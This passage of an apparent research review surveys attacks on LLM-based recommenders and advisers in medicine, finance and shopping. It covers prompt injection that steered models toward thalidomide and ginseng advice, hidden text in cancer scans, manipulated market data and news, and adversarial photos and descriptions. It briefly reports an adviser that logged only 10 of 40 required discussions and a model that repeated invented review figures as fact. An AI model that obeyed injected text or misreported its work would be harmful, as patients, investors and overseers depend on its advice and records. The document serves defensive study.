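A bigger limitation is that the attacker has to edit the customer's own message, which sellers and website owners normally can't do. Lee and colleagues suggest that a malicious browser extension could, and they simulated this in a follow-up test in October 2025. They tried to get three stronger models to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient, with five attempts each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so all five times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four times, while none did so without the attack. This is good evidence that the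 best models of late 2025 were vulnerable, although it covers only one scenario and newer models have since replaced them. But an extension that can rewrite the patient's message could probably also rewrite the answer on the screen, in which case the attacker wouldn't need to fool the model.

Thalidomide can cause severe birth defects, but it is a tightly controlled prescription drug, so people could not obtain it on a chatbot's advice alone. Red ginseng is easy to buy, so the ginseng scenarios, in which every attack succeeded, are closer to the promotion attacks on shopping assistants.

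A hidden instruction can also reach a medical model through an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 on images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients. When the prompt or an image contained an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, GPT-4o missed 89% of the cancers, up from 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 57%, up from 17%. Some of the added text was too faint or small for a person to notice easily. An attacker could send such images through an outside clinic that supplies scans to a hospital, without controlling the patient's device.

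### Stocks that don't suit the client

*Sell Me This Stock*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests AI financial advisers that look up market data before they recommend stocks. Eight models went through the same 23-turn conversations twice, once with correct data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, they made recommendations too risky for the client's stated profile in 65% to 99% of turns, but their NDCG, the usual ranking score, hardly changed.

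An earlier version of *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), with seven models, gives more detail. The study used real advisory conversations with ten clients. At each turn, the agent ranked a few stocks from a list of ten well-known ones, each with a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). A turn counted as unsuitable if any recommended stock scored above the client's limit, which was 2 for a cautious client and 3 for a moderate one. The attack reversed the risk scores, so that Tesla's went from 5 to 1. It also altered other market figures to match, added misleading headlines and inserted a very risky fund that looked safe.

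The table shows three stocks that an adviser recommends to a cautious client. The risk scores come from the study, but the relevance grades are invented. The study's own grades came from an expert ranking that was the same for every client.

| Position | With correct data | Risk | Grade | With manipulated data | Risk | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Verizon | 1 | 3 | Amazon | 4 | 3 |
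| 2 | Procter & Gamble | 1 | 2 | Simon Property | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | Linde | 2 | 2 | 3M | 4 | 2 |

When items have grades, NDCG divides each grade by log₂(position + 1), adds the results and compares the total with the best possible list. Both lists have the same total:

3/log₂ 2 + 2/log₂ 3 + 2/log₂ 4 ≈ 3 + 1.26 + 1 = 5.26.

The best list from these six stocks would have grades of 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 5.89. Both lists therefore have an NDCG of 5.26/5.89 ≈ 0.89, even though every stock in the second list is too risky for the client.

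Wu and colleagues also calculated a safety-adjusted version of NDCG, which gives unsuitable stocks a grade of zero and compares the list with the best suitable one. In the example, the first list would score 1 and the second 0. In the experiment, the attack lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's ordinary NDCG from 0.744 to 0.723 and its safety-adjusted score from 0.467 to 0.290. So NDCG can reflect the harm if the grades depend on the client's limit.

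Wu and colleagues tested whether NDCG held up only because the experts happened to like the riskier stocks. They reassigned the risk scores so that the stocks the experts liked least became the riskiest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still kept about 95% of its NDCG under attack.

### How much of this did the attack cause?

The advisers often made unsuitable recommendations without an attack, so the range of 65% to 99% doesn't measure the effect of the attack alone. In the earlier version, they made such recommendations in 46% to 78% of turns with correct data. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack raised the rate from 78% to 93%.

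Part of the reason is that the clients' messages became more adventurous. In one conversation, a client with a low stated risk tolerance chose Tesla at turn 12. The adviser included Tesla in its list, which counted as a violation of the stated profile. Having only ten stocks to choose from also made it hard to avoid risky ones.

The first turn shows the attack's effect more clearly, because the clients had not yet named any stocks. On that turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended something too risky to one of the ten clients when the data was correct, and to all ten when it was manipulated. The average over 23 turns hides much of this effect.

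Memory mattered less here than in the attacks on AgentCF. When Wu and colleagues manipulated only the current data, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 95%. When they corrupted only the memory, it was 83%, just five percentage points above normal.

An attacker who controlled the adviser's data source could reverse the risk scores, but a simple program that compared the scores with a reference list detected this in every turn. When Wu and colleagues changed the scores by no more than one point, which such a program might allow, the rate of unsuitable advice still reached 94%. An attacker who could only add misleading headlines changed which stocks Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended, but the rate of unsuitable advice was 79%, almost the same as with no attack.

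The models rarely treated the data as suspect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the reversed scores in about 5 of 230 turns, but each time it accepted them because of the other false figures. Asking a model to check its own answer didn't help, because it checked against the same false data. When another test had a model compare the data with its prior knowledge, the model flagged the manipulation in at least 99% of turns, but its recommendations were no more suitable overall. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same gap between detecting manipulation and acting on it in Paeng's earbud experiment.

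*Sell Me This Stock* therefore recommends a suitability check that uses data the agent can't influence. For example, a broker could use its own risk ratings to remove every stock above the client's limit. A similar check could block thalidomide for pregnant patients. A rule for ginseng would be harder to write, because ginseng may be harmless for one person and a dangerous substitute for treatment for another.

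### Headlines that lose money

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured the financial damage from altered news. They built an automated trading system that combines a price forecast with an LLM's analysis of headlines. In a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, the system traded ten large US stocks, starting with $1 million, and earned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% without the news.

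The attacker changed the headlines about one stock on one day in one of two ways. The first replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so that the system could not match the headline to the stock. The second added negative text that was invisible to human readers. Rizvani and colleagues repeated the simulation for every stock and every day with news. The table shows the results for FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text.

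| Result | Lookalike letters | Hidden text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines that misled the model | 99% | 66% |
| Average change in the 14-month return | −3.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

An average loss of 3.7 percentage points is about $37,000 on the starting sum. The worst case, Tesla on 28 February 2024, would have reduced the return from 19.2% to 1.5%. But the attacker could not reliably predict the result, and some attacks raised the return, by up to 4.6 points with the lookalike letters.

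These losses seem surprisingly large. All the news over 14 months added only about 11 points to the return, yet hiding one stock's headlines for a single day reduced it by about a third of that amount on average. Each trade affects how much money is available for later ones, so the simulated system may be very sensitive to small disturbances. It would help to know how much its return changes when a day's headlines go missing by accident.

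More capable models did better. Lookalike letters changed the return by an average of 0.5 points with OpenAI's o3 and 2.0 points with GPT-5, counting both gains and losses. The worst losses were 2 points with o3 and 7 points with GPT-5. Rizvani and colleagues also wrote a program that restores the original letters. It stopped this version of the attack completely, but other lookalike characters could get past it.

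This trading system buys and sells without asking anyone, so it is not a recommender, but it shows what could happen if a financial adviser had permission to trade. Of 27 finance professionals who answered a survey, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a bad trade. Their answers support the assumption that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens.

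### What raises the stakes

Some harm can't be undone. A shopper can usually return a pair of headphones, but a patient who delays cancer treatment can't get the time back. Financial losses vary more in how easily they can be reversed. A client can sell an unsuitable stock, though perhaps at a loss, and a client who needs the money soon can't wait for the price to recover.

The danger depends on the person as well as the product. The clinicians on Lee and colleagues' team rated a ginseng recommendation as moderately harmful for diabetes but highly harmful for cancer or active bleeding. A shopping assistant that recommends a supplement to someone with cancer is in effect giving medical advice, so shopping and health advice are not clearly separate.

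Many users also can't judge health or financial advice. A patient may never find out that a different treatment would have worked, whereas a viewer can tell within minutes that a film is dull. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) notes that many people who ask LLMs for investment advice have little financial knowledge and are more likely to trust the answer. It also found that LLMs consistently favour certain investments even without an attack, which would make a manipulated preference harder to notice.

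Asking the adviser whether a recommendation is safe may not protect the user. In the medical conversations, the patient asked about safety, yet 75 of the 108 attacked conversations ended with the harmful recommendation still in place. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was attacked as a financial adviser, it described high-risk stocks as "safe", "stable" or similar in 69% of the relevant turns.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a person approve any high-impact action, such as a change to a patient's medication. This protects hospital patients better than people who ask a chatbot at home, because a doctor would be much more likely than a patient to recognise, for example, that thalidomide is dangerous in pregnancy.

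Finally, the company that runs the adviser may not notice the harm if its tests measure something else. NDCG does not detect unsuitable stocks, and Goh and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. They cite an experiment in which false medical information made up 0.001% of a model's training data. The model became more likely to produce harmful text but did about as well as before on standard medical tests.

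Newer tests of financial advisers measure suitability more directly. *ShiJianBench* (2026) treats pushing a client into unsuitable risk as a serious violation and separately scores how well the advice fits the client. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) mostly compares an agent's actions with numerical limits instead of judging what it writes. Either could still miss an attack if the test used the same false risk scores as the adviser.

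Damage from manipulated data can be harder to detect in financial advice than in data analysis. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gave false tool results to data-analysis agents, and in its main test their success rates fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. The scores revealed the damage because the tasks had correct answers. Financial advice rarely has a single correct answer, and a stock that is too risky for one client may be a good choice for another.

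### Has anyone been hurt?

The medical and financial studies above are simulations, and none documents a patient injured or an investor ruined by an attack on an LLM adviser. Goh and colleagues write that the clinical stakes "are not theoretical", but their evidence for this is the training-data experiment. Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories, some by companies in health and finance, but did not count injuries.

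False financial news has caused real losses without LLMs, and Rizvani and colleagues mention two cases. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a US technology company, caused its share price to collapse, and the man behind it profited. These cases make it plausible that someone would attack an AI adviser for money, but they don't show how often such an attack would work.

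The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety, because the harm would be hard to trace. A patient would see the bad advice but not the hidden instruction. In the trading simulation, the system usually still made a profit after an attack, so its owner would have had little reason to investigate. An adviser may also keep poor records. In *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a financial adviser built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to log every substantive discussion but made only 10 entries for 40 such turns. In a separate test, an adviser built on the same model scored about 9 out of 10 for resisting manipulation in conversation. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news suppliers record where each headline came from and keep both its original code and the version people see, so that investigators can check for hidden changes.

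## Does this differ from attacks on conventional recommenders?

Attacks on LLM-based recommenders differ less from attacks on conventional ones than the early papers on LLM-empowered recommenders suggest. Researchers have pointed to six differences. Only one, that an LLM may obey a seller's text as an instruction, has no real precedent. Another was already present in attacks on conventional recommenders, and the remaining four are stronger forms of something that was.

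The answer largely depends on which conventional recommender is used for comparison. A pure conventional recommender ignores a seller's wording. But *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that many deployed systems were already hybrids. These also used information about the items, such as photos, which sellers often supplied. Hybrids are a fairer comparison because many LLM-empowered systems still rely on clicks too.

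### An attack through product photos

Cohen and colleagues showed that a seller could raise a product's ranking by changing its photo so slightly that shoppers would be unlikely to notice, and that this worked without retraining the recommender.

The systems they attacked pass each photo through ResNet, a public image-recognition model, which turns it into a vector of 2,048 numbers. They combine this vector with what they have learned from past purchases. Let s be the product's score for a user, f the photo's vector and p its pixels. The attacker needs to know how the score responds to each pixel:

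∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p.

Because ResNet is public, the attacker can calculate ∂f/∂p directly. To estimate ∂s/∂f, they upload a few dozen slightly different versions of the photo and watch how the product's rank changes, converting rank r among N products to a score of 1 − r/N. They then change every pixel slightly in the direction that should raise the score, and repeat this up to 20 times.

Cohen and colleagues paired 100 random users with random products from a catalogue of 455,412 clothing items. The attack got the product into the user's top 20 in 53% of cases, up from practically none. For each pair, the attacker had to copy the user's purchase history to a dummy account and upload 640 photos. When the attacker could see only the top 1% of the ranking, the success rate was 23%.

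With the same limited view, an attack aimed at users in general used 200 dummy accounts to watch the rankings and reached about 1.6% of users. By chance, it would have reached only about 0.004% (20/455,412).

The attack also worked for electronics, where photos improved the recommender's accuracy (measured by AUC) by just 2%. It succeeded in 27% of cases, which shows that a seller can exploit an input even when the system doesn't depend on it much. Researchers are still working on photo attacks, as *AUV-Fusion* (2025) shows.

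### Language, retraining and fake accounts

Text can work the same way as photos. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) attacks four hybrid recommenders that combine users' past behaviour with a vector for each item's description. None of them uses an LLM to choose items. The attacker trains a surrogate recommender, then trains a small language model to write descriptions that the surrogate scores highly.

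The target books' share of all top-20 places rose from 10.9% to 55.2% on a hybrid called HybridMF, but only from 9.7% to 10.4% on FDSA, which depends mostly on item IDs.

The 55% figure probably overstates the danger to a real shop. The targets made up 1% of a catalogue of about 10,000 books, so they should have started with about 1% of the places. Their average rank of around 550 suggests they were competing with only about 1,000 other books.

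The contrast between the two hybrids is more informative because it shows that a seller's words matter more when the system gives text more weight. An LLM-empowered recommender may have little except text to go on. It can also respond to what the text claims, so a false statement about a product's popularity can get it recommended. Language is therefore a more powerful tool for attackers, but its use is not new. Burke and colleagues compared misleading product descriptions to keyword-stuffed web pages in 2005.

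Attackers also still face the old trade-off between ranking and readability. Oh and colleagues note that a seller who piles up superlatives may produce a description that looks like spam. They asked five people to pick the most realistic description in each of 100 sets of three. The judges chose the attack's version 32 times and one by GPT-2, an older language model, 9 times. They presumably chose the original the other 59 times, so the attack's version often seemed less realistic than the original.

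Attacks on conventional recommenders could already work without retraining. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, attacked SASRec, a conventional recommender that predicts a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Replacing at most two films in each MovieLens-1M history, which averages 165 films, reduced NDCG@10 from 0.546 to 0.144, a loss of 74%. CheatAgent, with three insertions, reduced the same measure by 68% on the same dataset.

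The comparison is loose because Yue and colleagues had full access to the model, while CheatAgent used only output probabilities. But their program was designed to displace the system's top prediction, so it didn't require the user's actual next choice. They suggest that an attacker could alter a user's history through malware, or through a website that makes the user's browser send requests to another site. They cite earlier work that used the browser method on sites such as YouTube. By contrast, some attacks on LLM-empowered recommenders, including BadRec and PUDA, take effect only after retraining.

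A lone seller could also attack a hybrid recommender without adding fake ratings to its training data. The same seller may achieve more against an LLM-based recommender, because seller-written text can fill much of the prompt.

Evidence is mixed on whether changing text works better than using fake accounts. On RecFormer, Zhang and colleagues found title changes far more effective than fake accounts. But in preliminary tests on two other text-based recommenders, Wang and colleagues, who developed TextSimu, found that fake accounts worked better, though they considered the cost prohibitive. Small word changes never raised the target's HR@50 above 0.1% in those tests.

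### When the model obeys the text

Conventional recommenders have no counterpart to prompt injection. If a seller adds a command to a description, a system such as HybridMF turns it into numbers along with the other words. The command may change the product's rank by accident, but the system cannot follow it. An LLM may follow it because it receives the platform's instructions and the seller's text as one sequence of words. DrunkAgent exploits this by instructing an item's agent to stop updating its memory.

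Vulnerability to prompt injection is new to recommenders, but other LLM applications, such as email assistants and coding tools, can have it too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, counts prompt injection among the top ten risks for LLM applications.

Recommendation adds a strong commercial motive for attacks, since sellers compete for a few places on a list. It also makes a successful attack harder to notice. A shopper who asks for headphones and gets a manipulated recommendation still sees headphones, so the problem is less obvious than when an email assistant sends private files to a stranger.

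Not every LLM-based recommender is vulnerable to this attack. In encoder designs such as HLLM, the LLM outputs only a vector and can't carry out a command.

Older kinds of attack can be more dangerous than newer ones. In the comparison of 13 models by Chen, Ren and colleagues, fake pages that agreed with one another succeeded far more often than hidden instructions. Planting fake pages is much closer to traditional search spam than hiding instructions is. Hidden instructions can still work in other settings, as the tests of a personal assistant built on GPT-5 showed.

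### One text for several systems

An attack that works on many systems takes less work, because the attacker can develop it on one and use it on the rest. Titles that Zhang and colleagues altered to attack TALLRec also worked against CoLLM, and vice versa, but those altered to attack RecFormer did not work against either.

They conclude that attacks transfer only between recommenders with the same underlying LLM. That seems too strong for a test of three systems, and DrunkAgent's descriptions transferred from Llama 3 to GPT-3.5. A title can also transfer between tasks within one system. When Zhang and colleagues tuned toy titles for one of P5's recommendation tasks, the average score on another task rose from 0.377 to 0.417.

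The earlier photo attack also exploited a shared component, since it depended on the recommender's use of ResNet, which anyone could download. And a text written in plain language doesn't necessarily work on every model. In Paeng's experiment, the same instruction helped the earbuds on GPT-4o-mini and hurt them on Claude Opus 4.6.

The larger change is that one attack can reach assistants from several companies, because they can all retrieve the same web page. A fake rating normally affects only the site where the attacker posts it. The paid network that Tang and colleagues traced writes for AI assistants in general, so one article may influence several of them.

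### A persuasive reason for a bad recommendation

Conventional recommenders can also display explanations, such as a note that customers who bought one product also bought another. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe these older explanations as often poor and barely personalised. Hou and colleagues list personalised explanations among the new capabilities that generative models bring.

The LLM that explains a recommendation can be separate from the system that chose the item. *From latent factors to language* (2025) adds LLM-written explanations to a conventional recommender, so this risk can exist even when the ranking uses no text.

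*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how the system arrived at a recommendation, from a justification, which describes why the item might appeal to the user. An LLM can write a convincing justification that has nothing to do with how the system chose. The study uses justifications to encourage greener choices, but a seller's false claims could also shape what a justification says. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that explanations that aren't factual can still persuade people to accept recommendations.

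Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied how much people trust wrong answers that come with good explanations. They showed each of 205 people 40 quiz questions, with an AI's answer and explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Llama 3.3, an open LLM, wrote all the explanations in various styles. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

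In about 65% of cases, the reason was the explanation itself. In those cases, wrong answers scored 4.53 and right ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers scored 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all the ratings, people trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones. The results varied a lot by subject and difficulty.

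| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Easy questions, all subjects | 3.69 | 4.98 |

The results for health and business are worrying because people there trusted wrong answers more than right ones. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of this trust came from the explanations, because no group saw the answers without them. People who couldn't tell whether an answer was right might have trusted right and wrong answers equally even without explanations. Splitting the ratings by reason makes this harder to judge, because people who spotted a mistake would tend to say they had used their own knowledge, leaving those who missed it in the group that said they relied on the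 explanation.

Citations and statistics earned more trust in nearly every subject, while flattery and emotional language generally did worse than a neutral tone. With the most effective combination of styles, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. That figure is probably inflated, partly by chance, because it comes from the best of the 126 combinations Fan and colleagues compared, which averaged only about 65 ratings each.

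The participants rated quiz answers rather than choosing products. Fan and colleagues also assume an attacker who controls the explanation but not the answer, for example by tampering with the software between the model and the screen. Sellers can't normally do this, but they may not need to, because the model can write a misleading explanation itself. Claude Sonnet 5 did so when it repeated the tour operator's invented review figures as fact, though the attacker had changed only the source.

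Of the six, this is the hardest to classify as new or old. Conventional recommenders also gave reasons for their recommendations, and sellers have long made false claims. But on an ordinary product page, shoppers can see that a claim comes from the seller. An assistant may repeat the claim in its own words and adapt it to the shopper's request, so the shopper may not realize that it came from the seller.

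### Why the older tools fit badly

A detector of fake accounts checks the record of who rated or bought what. Changing an item's title doesn't change that record, so the detector gives the same result before and after the edit. If the attack works, the extra clicks come from real customers. Burke and colleagues' remedy of deleting the fake accounts doesn't help, because this attack doesn't use any.

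Platforms therefore need detectors that examine the text itself, such as RewriteDetection and P-Scanner. Unlike in a shilling attack, the platform knows which seller changed the title and can restore the old one. Fake-account detectors remain useful against attacks that combine new text with fake users, as PUDA and VirusCascade do.

Some older defences carry over better. AMR, one of the hybrids that Oh and colleagues attacked, was trained with small, deliberate disturbances to its inputs. Under the black-box attack, the target books' share of its top-20 places fell from 9.1% to 8.2%, though their average rank improved slightly. Yue and colleagues used similar training to protect SASRec, and it reduced the loss of NDCG@10 from 0.402 to 0.228.

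Older attack programs also handle text poorly. Ning and colleagues also fault reinforcement-learning attackers for starting without general knowledge. They tested one on P5, along with an LLM that simply wrote text to add to the end of the prompt. Both were limited to three insertions, as CheatAgent was. The table shows the relative loss of HR@5.

| Attacker | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
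| Reinforcement learning | 9% | 27% | 3% |
| LLM adding text at the end | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| CheatAgent | 71% | 70% | 31% |

The reinforcement-learning program and the LLM on its own both did badly. The genetic algorithm, also an old technique, came close to CheatAgent on MovieLens-1M. Searching for the most damaging insertion therefore seems to matter more than skill with language. Reinforcement learning still suits choosing items, and *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) applies it to conventional recommenders that predict a user's next choice.

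### Security or safety?

Some researchers use the word "safety" loosely. Ning and colleagues call the weakness in P5 and TALLRec a "safety vulnerability", but they measured lost accuracy. Cohen and colleagues describe their photo attack as a threat to "AI safety", although it promoted clothes and electronics.

Security fails when someone makes the system act against its operator's intentions, while safety fails when a user is harmed by following advice they trust, whether or not anyone attacked the system.

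Security and safety can fail separately. Fake ratings that promote a decent pair of headphones breach security but do the buyer little harm. The financial advisers that Wu and colleagues tested often recommended unsuitable stocks even with correct data, which is a safety problem without an attacker. *Just Ask for a Table* studies sponsored recommendations, where an instruction in the system prompt steers the model towards a paying company. This isn't a security breach, because the operator wants this result, but the user may still get worse advice. Both security and safety fail when an injected instruction gets a model to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient.

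Treating the problem as a security issue requires researchers to specify who the attacker is, what they can change and how they would respond to a defence. A filter that catches every known attack may fail once sellers learn how it works. But the usual security metrics are poor measures of harm, because a phone case and a cancer supplement that are shown equally often have the same exposure rate.

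The safety label draws attention to how serious the harm is and who is at risk. It also favours checks on the recommendation itself, such as a broker's own list of suitable stocks, which can stop bad advice whatever caused it. But the label alone gives a platform little reason to expect an attacker who adapts.

For films and headphones, the security label is usually enough. Health and finance need both, and Fan and colleagues combine them by counting an attack as successful only to the extent that people trust the wrong answer.

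### Which differences are new?

| Claimed difference | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attack is made of language | New in degree | Keyword stuffing is old and hybrids already used descriptions, but an LLM gives text more weight and responds to its claims |
| It can work without retraining | Not new | Altered photos and user histories already did this to conventional recommenders |
| One seller can mount it without fake accounts | New in degree | Sellers could already exploit photos and descriptions in hybrids, but their text can now fill much of the prompt |
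| The model may obey text as an instruction | New in kind | A conventional recommender has no way to carry out a command, though every LLM application shares the weakness |
| The same text may work on several systems | New in degree | Attackers already exploited shared components, but one web page can now reach several companies' assistants, with effects that vary by model |
| The model can write a persuasive reason | New in degree | Older systems gave stock reasons, while an LLM can repeat the attacker's claims as its own and fit them to the user |
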